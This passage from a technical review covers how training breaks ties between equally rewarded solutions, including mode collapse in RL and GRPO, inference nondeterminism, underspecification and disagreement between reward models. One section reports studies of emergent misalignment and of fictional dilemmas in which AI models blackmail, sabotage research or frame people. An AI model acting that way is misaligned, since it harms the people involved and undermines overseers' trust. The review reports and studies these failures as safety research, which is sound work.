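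The same type of policy could have stayed much closer to the filtered model, but the closest one, by one standard measure, would have passed only about 39% of the time. Dymetman presents the collapse as a qualitative prediction, not a theorem about large language models.

When Dymetman gave the policy enough memory to represent the filtered model exactly, the policy still collapsed at small β, so limited memory was not the only cause. Starting from a policy already trained at a moderate β greatly reduced the collapse. The course of training can therefore break a tie differently than the objective would.

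### How the path of training favours the likelier answer

*Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (Sinha, Elango and Liu, 2026) describes one way this can happen. It considers a policy that picks one of several outcomes. The policy stores an adjustable number, called a logit, for each outcome, and a softmax function turns the logits into probabilities. Training moves the logits smoothly in the direction that raises the average reward fastest, without a KL penalty.

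The logit of outcome i then changes at the rate p_i × a_i. Here p_i is the outcome's probability and a_i is its advantage, the outcome's reward minus the policy's current average reward. The probability appears because the policy samples a common outcome more often and so updates it more often. Subtracting the rates for two outcomes gives their Theorem 3.1:

d/dt log(p_i / p_j) = p_i a_i − p_j a_j

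Suppose outcomes 1 and 2 both earn a reward of 1 and have probabilities of 0.5 and 0.3. Outcome 3 earns 0 and has a probability of 0.2. The average reward is 0.8, so the first two outcomes each have an advantage of 0.2. The logarithm of the ratio of outcome 1's probability to outcome 2's changes at a rate of 0.5 × 0.2 − 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.04. This rate is positive, so the more likely of two equally rewarded outcomes becomes even more likely relative to the other.

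Sinha and colleagues' equation supports a weaker conclusion than the one they draw. They conclude that the leading action's advantage grows exponentially and that collapse is inevitable, even with equal rewards and regardless of KL regularisation or the optimisation algorithm.

If all three outcomes earn 1, the average is also 1, every advantage is zero, and the ratios do not change. Only noise can then shift the policy. Plain REINFORCE, the simplest policy-gradient method, makes whichever answer it samples more likely whenever the reward is positive. These updates cancel on average, but in a single run they can shift the policy towards one of the tied answers by chance.

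The drift also needs a worse outcome to feed on. In the example, the drift equals p₃ × (p₁ − p₂), so it fades as training eliminates outcome 3. Solving the equations from the same starting point gives these values:

| Outcome 3 (reward 0) | Outcome 1 | Outcome 2 | Ratio of 1 to 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 50% | 30% | 1.7 |
| 1% | 78% | 21% | 3.8 |
| 0.1% | 90% | 9.5% | 9.5 |
| 0.01% | 96.5% | 3.5% | 28 |

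The ratio grows without limit, roughly in proportion to the square root of training time, which is far slower than exponential growth. Late in training, each further row takes about ten times as long to reach as the row before.

A KL penalty opposes the drift. It changes the objective, so the theorem no longer applies as written. It also adds a term to the equation that pulls the ratio back towards its reference value. If the reference probabilities are also 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, this pull is zero at first, so the ratio rises above 5 to 3, then returns to it if training continues long enough. With a small penalty coefficient β, the return is slow, and a developer who stops early gets a policy more lopsided than the optimum.

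The choice of optimiser also matters. Natural gradient ascent rescales each step according to how much the step changes the policy's probabilities. For this simple policy, it changes the log-ratio at a rate of a_i − a_j, which is zero for tied outcomes.

An experiment by Sinha and colleagues shows that a practical algorithm, GRPO, can still collapse onto one of two equally rewarded outcomes. On a small grid, 35 paths led to outcome A and 7 to outcome B. The model reached both early in training, but by the end it reached A nearly 100% of the time, despite a bonus for randomness. It favored A simply because more paths led there. A coding model might similarly come to prefer whichever kind of passing patch it can write in more ways.

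Their remedy, inverse probability scaling, divides each outcome's reward by its current probability. With R as the sum of the rewards of all outcomes, the equation becomes

d/dt log(p_i / p_j) = (r_i − r_j) − (p_i − p_j) × R

For the two tied outcomes above, the drift changes from +0.04 to −0.4, and the outcomes move towards equal probability. In practice, the algorithm estimates probabilities from the sampled group. If six of eight correct answers are X and two are Y, each X gets a reward of 1/0.75, or about 1.3, and each Y gets 1/0.25, or 4.

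Sinha and colleagues tested the method on HypoSpace, a set of puzzles that each have several valid answers, and measured the share of valid answers that the model found.

| Task | GRPO | With inverse probability scaling |
|---|---|---|
| Causal graphs | 16.0% | 43.9% |
| 3D structures | 31.6% | 90.0% |
| Boolean expressions | 9.5% | 60.7% |

The gains are large, although the causal-graph result varied between about 18% and 44% depending on the group size and a setting that limits extreme weights. The method also requires outcomes that an algorithm can recognise and count, which is easy for a graph with four nodes but hard for an essay.

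At its optimum, the method makes each outcome's probability proportional to its reward. Outcomes with rewards of 1, 1 and 0.5 end up at 40%, 40% and 20%, so the policy still produces a clearly worse outcome a fifth of the time. *Mode collapse in RL may be fueled by the update equation*, an earlier forum post, proposes an update rule that limits how far a given reward can move the policy. In the simplest setting, a reward gap of 1 produces a split of 73% to 27% instead of a complete preference. A commenter raised a similar objection to this rule, arguing that if one action saves a life and another is murder, the policy should collapse completely onto the first.

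### Lost alternatives on new problems

The design of a training method can also widen the probability gap between equally correct answers. Nicolicioiu and colleagues studied self-distillation, in which a model learns from a copy of itself that is given a correct answer to the same question. The copy assigns more probability to responses that resemble the answer it was given, which is usually of the most common kind.

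Suppose the starting model is nine times as likely to give X as Y, and that seeing a sampled correct answer doubles the probability of X on average but leaves Y's unchanged. Under their formula, the optimal ratio of X to Y is 18 without a KL penalty and about 12.7 with a penalty of β = 1. Ordinary reinforcement learning with a KL penalty would keep the ratio at 9.

The researchers then tested whether the lost alternatives mattered. They trained a small language model, Qwen3-1.7B, to find paths through graphs in which several routes reached a target node. Some routes had 11 nodes and others 15, so the model could succeed by learning only the short ones. The self-distilled models did well on familiar graphs and on larger ones. They failed almost completely, even with many attempts, on a third set of graphs with broken links on the routes to one of the two target nodes. Models trained with GRPO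 and an explicit bonus for varied routes did better on this set.

Training had treated every valid route as a success, so neglecting some routes did not hurt performance until the test graphs blocked others. The model lost capability rather than choosing a harmful action, but this is one of the few direct demonstrations that how training breaks a tie affects results under new conditions. Supplying more varied correct answers from other models did not restore the variety.

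On multiple-choice science questions, the loss shows up only when the model gets several attempts, so a developer who checks only single-attempt accuracy would miss it. With Olmo-3-7B-Instruct, an open model, self-distillation reached 69.1% accuracy on a single attempt, compared with 62.0% for GRPO. But the chance of at least one correct answer in 16 attempts was 75.5% with self-distillation and 84.0% with GRPO.

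### When a whole group ties

GRPO gets no signal from a prompt when all attempts earn the same reward. *On Effectiveness and Efficiency of Agentic Tool-calling and RL Training* (2026) calls these zero-variance prompts. They become common as a model improves. With eight attempts per prompt and a 50% pass rate, all eight attempts pass or all eight fail less than 1% of the time. At a pass rate of 95%, all eight pass about 66% of the time, and at 99%, about 92% of the time.

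Once most groups are unanimous, the reward no longer changes the mixture of patches A and B. Only a KL penalty, if there is one, and the side effects of updates on other prompts can still shift it. The mixture therefore changes little, so it depends heavily on how the tie was broken earlier.

GRPO's updates give chance a large role in that earlier period. *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026) proves that, with pass/fail rewards, the size of the update for a prompt equals the standard deviation of the group's rewards, √(k(G − k)) / G for k passes among G attempts. This is zero for a unanimous group and largest for an even split. Each passing attempt has an advantage of √(failures / passes), so a single pass among eight attempts gets √7, about 2.6, while each of seven passes gets about 0.4. *Spurious Advantage Hidden in GRPO* (2026) warns that the lone success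 may be a lucky guess. If a model that usually fails the calendar task happens to submit patch B first, GRPO strongly reinforces B before the model has sampled A.

*EP-GRPO* (2026) surveys several methods for handling unanimous groups. DAPO, a variant of GRPO, detects these groups and resamples, which leaves the tie unbroken. RL-ZVP creates non-zero advantages from the policy's entropy at each token, which measures how uncertain the model is about the next piece of text. This restores a training signal, but it also breaks ties using the model's uncertainty, which may be unrelated to which patch is better.

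Near-ties give only a weak training signal. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* shows that learning is slow when rewards vary little across the starting policy's own outputs, so the same reward model may train one language model quickly and another slowly. For two equally likely answers, a reward gap of 0.01 moves the log-ratio of their probabilities a hundred times more slowly than a gap of 1.

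GRPO removes this protection by dividing by the group's standard deviation. Suppose a reward model scores four answers 0.50, 0.51, 0.50 and 0.51. The mean is 0.505 and the standard deviation is 0.005, so the advantages are −1, +1, −1 and +1, the same as if the scores had been 0, 1, 0 and 1. If the difference of 0.01 is only the reward model's error, GRPO trains on that error as strongly as it would on a real difference in quality.

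### Rounding errors at temperature zero

The hardware can break a tie even after training has fixed the policy. Developers often run a language model at temperature zero, also called greedy decoding, where the model always picks the most probable next token (a word or piece of a word). In principle, the same prompt should then always produce the same response.

The same model often gives different outputs for the same prompt, because computers round numbers and the result of a sum depends on the order of the additions. In double-precision arithmetic, (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 gives 0.6000000000000001, while 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3) gives 0.6. Graphics processors (GPUs) split long sums among many parallel threads, and *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) explains that the order can change with the scheduling of those threads. It can also change with the number of other users' requests that a server processes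 in the same batch. *Stochastic CHAOS* (2026) gives an example in which the next word is "eggs" in one run and "butter" in another, with the same model and prompt.

*Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) compared greedy decoding across 12 combinations of GPU type, number of GPUs and batch size. Accuracy and response length varied with the configuration. Responses diverged where the two most probable tokens were so close in probability that a rounding difference could swap their order, and every later token was then conditioned on different preceding text.

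These are near-ties in the model's probabilities, not in reward, but the two can coincide. If training leaves patches A and B about equally likely, the tokens where their texts first differ may have almost equal probabilities. A developer's test server could then produce A while a customer's server produces B.

The number format strongly influences which action the model takes. BF16, a common 16-bit format, stores the fractional part of a number in 7 bits, while FP16 uses 10. Between 16 and 32, neighbouring BF16 numbers are 0.125 apart, so logits of 20.03 and 20.05 would both round to 20, and the order of the vocabulary list would break the tie. FP16 would keep them apart. In the study, outputs barely varied between configurations with the 32-bit format FP32, but it uses more memory and is slower. Some systems instead use software that fixes the order of the additions, which gives identical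 outputs whatever the batch size. A model that slightly favours the first token of patch B will then submit patch B on every run.

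## Do models that perform equally well in training differ under new conditions?

A random seed or a rounding error can determine which of several equally rewarded models a developer gets. This matters only if those models behave differently under new conditions. Researchers have tested whether they do by training the same model many times and comparing the results. Most of the evidence concerns predictors, which label an input instead of acting on it, so accuracy takes the place of reward.

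D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, give many examples of underspecification, in which models perform equally well on held-out data (data set aside from the same source as the training data). Their simplest example is an epidemic forecast. While nearly everyone is still susceptible, infections grow at a rate of b − 1/D, where b is the transmission rate and D is the number of days a person stays infectious. Early case counts therefore determine this difference but not b or D separately. If the growth rate is 0.1 per day, both b = 0.6 with D = 2 and b = 0.15 with D = 20 fit the counts. In the standard model, about 1.5% of the population is infected at the peak in the first case and about 30% in the second. When D'Amour and colleagues fitted such a model, the forecast depended on the value of D from which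 the fitting procedure started.

### Changing only the random seed

For deep networks, D'Amour and colleagues used a simple protocol:

1. Train a model several times on the same data with the same code, changing only the random seed or another arbitrary choice.
2. Confirm that the held-out scores are almost equal.
3. Run stress tests, which use inputs that differ from the training data in a way that matters in practice.

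A wide spread in scores on the stress tests is evidence of underspecification, especially if held-out scores do not predict which models do well. A more familiar failure occurs when a misleading cue improves held-out accuracy. Some skin-cancer classifiers, for example, relied on the ink marks that doctors draw around suspicious lesions. Because training favors such a cue, identically trained models should all fail in the same way, whereas only some models from an underspecified pipeline fail.

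In one case study of image classifiers, the researchers trained 50 copies of ResNet-50, a standard network, on the ImageNet collection of photographs. They also fine-tuned 30 copies of BiT, a larger network already trained on another image collection. The table gives average accuracy, with the standard deviation between copies in percentage points.

| Test images | ResNet-50 | BiT |
|---|---|---|
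| Ordinary ImageNet | 75.9% (0.1) | 86.2% (0.1) |
| Pixelated | 19.7% (2.4) | 55.5% (0.8) |
| Altered contrast | 9.1% (0.8) | 46.2% (1.9) |
| Altered brightness | 60.7% (0.3) | 72.3% (0.2) |
| Objects in unusual settings | 25.9% (0.2) | 52.0% (0.5) |

The spread in accuracy between copies of ResNet-50 was more than 20 times as large on pixelated images as on ordinary ones. The standard deviation on pixelated images was 2.4 points, so the best and worst of 50 copies would typically differ by around ten points. Accuracy on ordinary images did not reliably predict accuracy on the corrupted ones. The increase in spread depended heavily on the kind of change, and altered brightness had little effect.

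Another case study used BERT, a language model from 2018. The researchers pretrained it five times with different seeds, then fine-tuned each version 20 times to judge how similar two sentences are. The scores from all 100 models correlated strongly with human ratings (0.87 to 0.90). In the stress test, the models compared "a doctor is walking" with "a woman is walking" and with "a man is walking", and did the same for other professions. A model with no gender association would score both pairs equally. The correlation between the difference in scores and the actual share of women in each profession was 0.3 in some models and 0.7 in others. The pretraining seed clearly affected this correlation, so part of the variation arose before fine-tuning.

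### One hundred models and a swapped sentence

In *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019) found an even wider spread. They fine-tuned the same pretrained BERT 100 times to judge whether one sentence implies another. The runs differed only in the order of the training examples and the starting weights of the final layer. Held-out accuracy ranged from 83.6% to 84.8%, and on average two models gave the same label to 93.1% of the held-out examples.

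The researchers then used sentence pairs designed to expose the shortcut of answering "yes" whenever all the words of the second sentence appear in the first. The correct answer for the pairs below is always "no", and random guessing would score 50%.

| First sentence → second sentence | Lowest | Average | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|
| The doctor visited the lawyer → The lawyer visited the doctor | 0% | 19% | 66% |
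| The tourist by the manager saw the artists → The artists saw the manager | 4% | 41% | 76% |
| The doctors saw the athlete and the judge → The athlete saw the judge | 12% | 45% | 72% |
| The student was stopped by the doctor → The student stopped the doctor | 0% | 1% | 4% |

In the first three rows, the training data left the models' answers largely undetermined. The last row shows that comparing retrained models can miss a failure they share. All 100 models failed on passive sentences, so the comparison would have suggested that their answers were reliable.

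According to *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023), later work found that the models that relied on the shortcut and those that used grammar lie in separate basins of the loss landscape. These basins are regions of weights with low error, and a model would have to get worse before it could move from one to the other.

Chance in the choice of test sentences cannot explain a range from 0% to 66%, but smaller spreads need more caution, because some models do better on a finite test set by luck. *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets* (2023) fine-tuned the smaller version of BERT 1,000 times on another language task. The standard deviation of the error rate between runs was 0.80 percentage points on the test set, but only an estimated 0.21 on an unlimited test set. For the larger version of BERT, the estimate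 was 2.08, so most of its variation was real. D'Amour and colleagues compared ten classifiers of skin conditions. The models differed by more than chance would readily explain for one skin type (p = 0.03), but not for three others.

### Training models to use different features

Retraining with new random seeds can miss alternative solutions because training tends to find the same easy one each time. Teney, Peyrard and Abbasnejad (2022), in *Predicting is not Understanding*, therefore trained several models together and penalised them for relying on the same features.

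Their method uses each model's input gradient, a list of numbers showing how much the output changes when each part of the input changes slightly. For two models with gradients g₁ and g₂, the penalty is the squared cosine of the angle between them:

cos²(g₁, g₂) = (g₁ · g₂)² / (|g₁|² × |g₂|²)

Suppose an image has only two features, the object's shape and the background. Two models that use only shape both have the gradient (1, 0), so the penalty is 1. If one of them instead uses only the background, its gradient is (0, 1) and the penalty falls to 0. Training adds this penalty to the usual prediction error, so each model has to fit the data in a different way.

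This penalty alone allows a trivial solution in which each model relies on a different handful of pixels. A second penalty therefore discourages sensitivity to changes that never occur in natural images. The researchers use unlabelled images, ideally including the kind expected in use, to estimate which changes are natural.

They tested the method on collages of four small pictures: a handwritten digit, a house number, an item of clothing and a vehicle. Each picture predicted the label perfectly in training, but only one did in each of the four tests. A model trained the ordinary way scored 99.8% when that picture was the handwritten digit and about 50%, no better than guessing, on each of the other three tests. Among eight models trained with both penalties and then fine-tuned, the best on each test scored 99.7%, 90.9%, 81.4% and 67.4%, close to the scores of models trained directly on the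 test conditions.

The method also revealed a tie that changing the seed had not. Camelyon17 is a collection of tissue images from several hospitals, and the task is to detect tumours in images from a hospital not used in training. Teney and colleagues kept most of a trained network fixed and retrained only its final classifier. With ordinary training, accuracy at the new hospital was 68.4% and barely changed between seeds. With the penalties, accuracy varied widely between models, and the best of 12 reached 82.5% on average after further refinement. The fixed part of the network already contained the more useful features, but the ordinary classifier did not use them. Teney and colleagues chose the best model using labels from the new hospital, so the result shows what accuracy was possible with this network, not what a developer without those labels would have achieved.

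### Near-optimal agents that take different routes

Agents can also succeed in several ways. Kumar, Kumar and colleagues (2020), in *One Solution is Not All You Need*, trained simulated robots to keep several solutions to one task. Their method, called SMERL, uses a single network with an extra input z, which is fixed at the start of each attempt and tells the network which of, say, five policies to follow. A second network, the discriminator, looks at the robot's current state s and estimates the probability q(z|s) that the robot is following policy z. The robot's reward is then

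task reward + c × [1 if the attempt's return is within ε of the best, otherwise 0] × (log q(z|s) − log p(z))

where c sets the size of the diversity bonus and p(z) is 1/5 for five policies. If the discriminator is certain which policy is running, the term in the last brackets is log 5, or about 1.6. If the discriminator can only guess, the term is 0. The policies therefore earn a bonus for visiting recognisably different states, but only while they also do the task almost as well as possible. The researchers estimate the best return by training an ordinary agent first.

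The table shows the returns of five such policies for a running robot that has to reach a goal. Values closer to zero are better. The robot was never pushed during training.

| Force of the push | Policy 1 | Policy 2 | Policy 3 | Policy 4 | Policy 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (as in training) | −86 | −87 | −133 | −77 | −72 |
| 300 | −223 | −357 | −398 | −1,239 | −424 |
| 500 | −869 | −528 | −284 | −1,196 | −670 |
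| 900 | −1,249 | −1,238 | −1,425 | −1,264 | −1,283 |

The gap between the best and worst policies grew from 61 without a push to 1,016 at a force of 300. Policy 5, the best in training, was the second worst at that force, and policy 3, the worst in training, was the best at a force of 500. At 900 every policy did badly, so the choice between them mattered much less. This experiment directly measures how much performance varied in deployment, but the policies were only nearly tied in training, and the method had deliberately made them different.

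At test time, SMERL runs each policy once in the changed environment and keeps the one with the highest return. On three simulated robots, it was at least as robust as ordinary training to obstacles, pushes and motor failures. A single policy trained against an adversary that disturbs the robot did better than a single ordinary policy under pushes and motor failures, but worse when there was an obstacle.

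The theory behind SMERL covers only new environments whose best policy was already nearly optimal in training and follows the same path in both settings. It also assumes that the robot can safely make five trial runs and receives a correct reward for each. The method would be unsafe for a robot that might fall down a staircase on its first attempt.

### Bad medical advice, or bad advice about everything

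When several solutions fit the training data, training may still find one much more easily than the others. One example comes from research on emergent misalignment, in which a language model fine-tuned on harmful examples from one narrow area also tends to behave badly in unrelated areas.

In *Narrow Misalignment is Hard, Emergent Misalignment is Easy*, Turner, Soligo and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned a chat model on 6,000 examples of bad medical advice. Both "give bad medical advice" and "behave badly in general" are rules that fit these examples. After ordinary fine-tuning, the model gave bad advice on about 60% of medical questions and misaligned answers to about 40% of general ones.

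The narrow rule was available, but the researchers had to force the model to learn it. They added a KL penalty for changing the model's answers to questions outside medicine. The resulting model gave bad medical advice up to 65% of the time and no misaligned answers to the general questions. They then compared the narrow and general solutions in three ways:

- Efficiency. They scaled the changes made by fine-tuning up and down, and measured the training loss at each size. The general solution achieved a lower loss with a smaller change to the model.
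- Stability under noise. They replaced the fine-tuned weights x with √(1 − ε²)x + εy, where y is random noise at right angles to x. The training loss of the narrow solution rose faster as ε increased.
- Stability under further training. They removed the KL penalty from a model with the narrow solution and continued training on the medical data. The model went back to the general solution.

Even at its best size, the narrow solution had a higher training loss than the general one, so the two were not exactly tied and minimising loss would favour the general solution. A reader suggested in the discussion below the post that the general rule has an advantage because it doesn't require the model to identify which questions are medical, though this is still a hypothesis. Training loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the recorded answer. Suppose a model that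 always gives bad advice assigns a harmful answer about jaw pain a probability of 0.9, for a loss of 0.105. A model that gives bad advice only on medical questions, and assigns a 95% probability to this question being medical, might give the same answer a probability of 0.95 × 0.9 = 0.855, for a loss of 0.157.

*What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* gives some evidence that training strongly favours the general solution. Its experiments tested 29 learning-rate schedules on one model and one kind of data. None improved behaviour in other areas without raising the training loss.

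The general solution can differ from case to case, however. *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (2026) extracted the internal direction associated with misalignment from a model trained on insecure code. Removing that direction from a second model, built on the same base model but trained on bad medical advice, made its behaviour worse, although removing the second model's own direction helped. Superficial features of the data also matter. In *An Emergent Mirage* (2026), differences in response length largely explained why a small number of good examples seemed to undo the misalignment almost at once.

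### Passing the test without fixing the problem

Training on cases that resemble a test can make models tie on that test. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) studied fictional dilemmas in which an AI system can blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame someone for a crime. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved in 22% of them.

The researchers first trained the model on about 10,000 similar scenarios in which the assistant behaved well, which reduced the rate only to 15%. Adding ethical reasoning to the example answers lowered it to about 3%, and a larger set of such examples lowered it to about 1%. They then trained on quite different data, in which a user faces an ethical dilemma and the assistant gives thoughtful advice, and got the same improvement with about one twenty-eighth as much text.

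The two approaches did equally well on the dilemmas but differed on a broader automated audit. Training on test-like scenarios did not reduce misbehaviour in the audit, while the model trained to give advice had the best overall result.

Kutasov and colleagues also report that Claude Sonnet 4.5, whose training included scenarios similar to the test, almost never used blackmail but misbehaved in unfamiliar situations far more often than Claude Opus 4.5. This is weaker evidence because the two models differ in many other ways.

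### The same fine-tuning after different earlier training

Earlier training data can also influence which solution a model learns, as can the order of examples and the learning rate. Kutasov and colleagues trained some base models on synthetic documents about Anthropic's principles for Claude and stories about AI systems behaving well. They then fine-tuned these models, and others that had not been trained on the documents, on general chat data. A large, carefully designed set of documents reduced the rate of blackmail from 65% to 19%. In a separate experiment, the benefit of such documents persisted through later reinforcement learning.

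Other experiments suggest the same. *Pretraining Representation Lottery Determines Fine-tuning Generalization* (2026) links how well a model generalises after fine-tuning to the internal representations it formed in pretraining. *Knowledge That Is Linear Before Fine-Tuning Generalizes After It* (2026) reports that if a linear formula could read a type of fact from a model's internal activity before fine-tuning, new relations built on that type of fact generalised better afterwards. This held in all 11 models tested.

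A model's earlier training can also affect how much it retains after later fine-tuning. *Early Data Exposure Improves Robustness to Subsequent Fine-Tuning* (2026) compared pairs of models that differed only in whether they had been trained on some of the specialised data early. Performance on that data straight after specialised training did not predict how much early exposure would help a model retain that performance after fine-tuning on other data.

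*Generalization Dynamics of LM Pre-training* (2026) continued pretraining a partly trained version of OLMo3-32B, an open language model. With randomly chosen data, the model switched back and forth on one test between copying a pattern and applying the intended rule. Selecting the data could keep it on either behaviour. The experiment was preliminary and used only that test, but it suggests that when pretraining stops can also break a tie.

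The evidence on whether pretraining data affects emergent misalignment is mixed. *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* (2026) varied how much of a small artificial model's pretraining data showed the misaligned way of doing its tasks. For a hard task, this amount affected how far misalignment spread after the same narrow fine-tuning. But in *Alignment Pretraining* (2026), four language models with different pretraining data about AI all became broadly misaligned after fine-tuning on each of three harmful datasets. No pretraining condition was consistently better, so good behaviour before fine-tuning did not guarantee resistance to it.

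### When better performance in training carries over

Models largely keep their ranking under many changes in conditions. In *Accuracy on the Line*, Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) trained more than 3,000 image models of many designs and compared their accuracy on familiar and shifted data. When both accuracies were rescaled with the inverse of the normal cumulative distribution, the models often fell almost perfectly on a straight line. For 1,060 models tested on a newly collected version of a standard image set, the line explained 99.5% of the variation. For satellite images from later years, judged by accuracy in the worst-performing region, it explained 98.4%. Models stayed on the same line even when larger training sets, longer training or different settings changed their accuracy.

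This is strong evidence that improving held-out accuracy usually helps under these shifts, but equally accurate models may still differ. The line fits so well partly because the models range from very weak to very strong. If accuracy on the shifted data has a standard deviation of 15 points across the models, a line that explains 99.5% of the variance still leaves a typical error of about one point. Only this remaining variation matters when a developer compares models with the same held-out score.

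Accuracy under familiar conditions sometimes does not predict accuracy under new ones. On the Camelyon17 tissue images, models with 95% accuracy at familiar hospitals ranged from about 50% to 95% at a new one. Averaging each model's results over ten training runs did not remove the variation.

Miller and colleagues offer a simple theory of when the line should appear. The examples of each class form a round cloud in a space with many dimensions, and the shift moves the clouds in a random direction, brings them closer together or widens them. If the distance between the clouds changes by a factor a and their width by a factor w, then for any linear classifier

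Φ⁻¹(new accuracy) ≈ (a / w) × Φ⁻¹(old accuracy)

where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal curve. With a = 0.7 and w = 1, a classifier with 95% accuracy falls to 87.5%, and one with 90% falls to 81.5%. The random movement hardly matters, because in a space with many dimensions a random direction is nearly at right angles to whatever direction a given classifier uses.

The result depends on the shift being unrelated to how the trained models differ. D'Amour and colleagues analysed the opposite case in a simple network with random features. They chose a small shift to exploit one network's weights, and that network's error roughly tripled. An equally accurate network with different random weights was almost unaffected.

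Non-adversarial shifts can also have this effect. When Miller and colleagues added random noise of equal strength to every pixel, the line explained only 44% of the variation in accuracy. When the noise followed the same pattern of variation as the images, the line explained 93%. A likely reason is that the first kind of noise adds variation in directions where natural images hardly vary. Training leaves a classifier's sensitivity in those directions largely undetermined, much as it left the robot's response to lava undetermined.

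Better held-out accuracy can even accompany worse performance under new conditions. *Accuracy on the wrong line* (Sanyal, Hu and colleagues, 2024) shows that this can happen when some training labels are wrong and the inputs contain many irrelevant features. *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets* (2022) uses the term "misspecification" for an inverse relationship, because the training objective rewards the wrong solution. In an underspecified task, by contrast, a good solution is among those that score best in training, but the score does not distinguish it from the others.

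A developer cannot tell from held-out accuracy alone which of these situations applies, but a few labelled examples from the new conditions may be enough. On Camelyon17, Teney and colleagues set aside 1% of the new hospital's images, fewer than 1,000. The models' accuracy on that sample correlated at 99.87% with their accuracy on the full test.

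## Do reward models trained on the same preferences agree on new outputs?

As with other predictors, retraining a reward model with a new random seed can expose underspecification. Identically trained reward models have almost equal accuracy on familiar data, but they often disagree about which of several new answers is best. This disagreement has further consequences because developers then train a policy on the chosen reward model's scores.

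### Twenty-five reward models for each task

Most later work starts from an experiment by Eisenstein and colleagues, who pretrained five copies of T5, an older Google language model. The copies differed only in the random seed, which set the starting weights and the sample of pretraining text. The researchers then fine-tuned each copy five times with different seeds, producing 25 reward models per task at each of three model sizes. Comparing reward models from the same copy with those from different copies separates the effects of the fine-tuning and pretraining seeds.

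They used three tasks:

- Summarising Reddit posts, with human comparisons of summaries as training data.
- Replying helpfully in a conversation, also with human comparisons.
- Summarising news articles without adding false claims. For this task the reward models learned from labels on single examples that state whether one text follows from another.

The largest models, with 3 billion parameters, averaged 71.4%, 69.2% and 91.3% accuracy on held-out data for the three tasks, and accuracy barely varied among the 25 models.

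The researchers then had a policy write 16 answers to each prompt and recorded which one each reward model scored highest. The table shows how often two reward models chose the same answer. Random choices would match about 6% of the time.

| Size of reward model | Reddit, different pretraining | Reddit, same pretraining | Helpful replies, different pretraining | Helpful replies, same pretraining |
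|---|---|---|---|---|
| 220 million | 45% | 70% | 41% | 62% |
| 770 million | 39% | 65% | 41% | 58% |
| 3 billion | 40% | 57% | 44% | 55% |

Reward models with different pretraining seeds chose different answers more than half the time at every size. Models fine-tuned from the same pretrained model agreed more often, so a developer who varies only the fine-tuning seed will underestimate how much the preference data leaves undetermined.

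When reward models choose different answers, little harm is done if the best few are nearly tied. With the largest Reddit models, a randomly drawn summary scored 0.67 on average. The summary that a model scored highest among 16 received 2.45 from that model and 2.02 from models with other pretraining seeds. About three quarters of the apparent improvement therefore remained when other models did the scoring, which suggests that many of the disagreements were between good answers with similar scores. The loss of the other quarter still matters, because the first model partly selected answers that it happened to overrate.

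Agreement fell further during reinforcement learning. Every 2,000 training steps, Eisenstein and colleagues sampled five summaries per prompt from the current policy and measured how similarly pairs of reward models ranked them. The rank correlation dropped most when the KL penalty was weak and the reward models had different pretraining. The researchers attribute the drop to the policy moving away from the kind of text people had compared. Training may also have made the five summaries more alike, which would lower the correlation by creating more near-ties, and the measurement does not separate these two causes.

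### How disagreement should depend on the gap

A short calculation shows how quickly disagreement should fall as two answers move apart. Suppose that each reward model's estimate of a gap D is normally distributed around D with standard deviation s, independently of the other models. A model then ranks the two answers in the right order with probability q, the normal probability below D/s. Two models disagree if the first is right and the second wrong, or the reverse, so the probability of disagreement is

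2q(1 − q)

| Gap D | Two models disagree | Five models all agree |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 6% |
| 0.5s | 43% | 16% |
| s | 27% | 42% |
| 2s | 4% | 89% |
| 3s | 0.3% | 99% |

These numbers illustrate a mechanism and do not describe real reward models. The weakest assumption is that the models' errors are independent. If the errors of two models have a correlation of ρ, the models disagree about an exact tie with probability arccos(ρ)/π, which is 50% when ρ is 0, 33% when it is 0.5, and 14% when it is 0.9. Models with very similar errors usually break a tie in the same direction, so a developer who compares them would mistake the tie for a clear preference.

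None of the experiments discussed here sorts disagreement between reward models by the size of the reward gap between two outputs. The closest is a check in *Uncertainty Estimation for Language Reward Models* (Gleave and Irving, 2022), which groups predictions by confidence. Confidence is a logistic function of the gap, so predictions with a confidence between 50% and 55% are those with a gap of less than about 0.2. The predictions were well calibrated, in that people chose the higher-scored summary about 60% of the time when the model gave it a 60% chance. But the check compares predictions with human choices and does not count how often the models contradict each other. According to *Learning Guarantee of Reward Modeling Using Deep Neural Networks* (2025), theoretical analyses of pairwise comparisons also often overlook the role of reward differences.

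It would take little new work to test directly whether reward models disagree more on pairs of answers with small reward gaps. Half of an ensemble could be used to estimate the gap for each pair, and the other half to measure disagreement. Using the same models for both would by itself produce a correlation between small gaps and disagreement.

A reward gap can also become unreliable when the inputs change. In *A Baseline Analysis of Reward Models' Ability To Accurately Analyze Foundation Models*, LeVine, Pikus and colleagues (2023) tested one reward model on English summaries and on machine translations into French, Spanish and German. Accuracy fell from 72.3% to 70.3% with only the prompts translated, 65.7% with only the answers translated, and 64.4% with both translated. They also replaced, inserted and deleted words at random. With a little of this noise in the answers, accuracy fell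 faster than confidence, so the model was overconfident just outside its training range. With heavy noise, confidence fell too. The model is old and the noise artificial, but the pattern suggests that a large gap between two answers doesn't rule out a tie.

### Combining the scores

A natural remedy is to score each answer with several reward models and combine the scores. The arbitrary constants in the scores complicate this because they can differ between models as well as between prompts. Suppose models 1 and 2 score answer A one point above answer B, and model 3 scores B one point above A.

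| | Model 1 | Model 2 | Model 3 | Mean | Median | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, arbitrary constants | 11 | −9 | 0 | 0.67 | 0 | −9 |
| B, arbitrary constants | 10 | −10 | 1 | 0.33 | 1 | −10 |
| A, centred scores | 0.5 | 0.5 | −0.5 | 0.17 | 0.5 | −0.5 |
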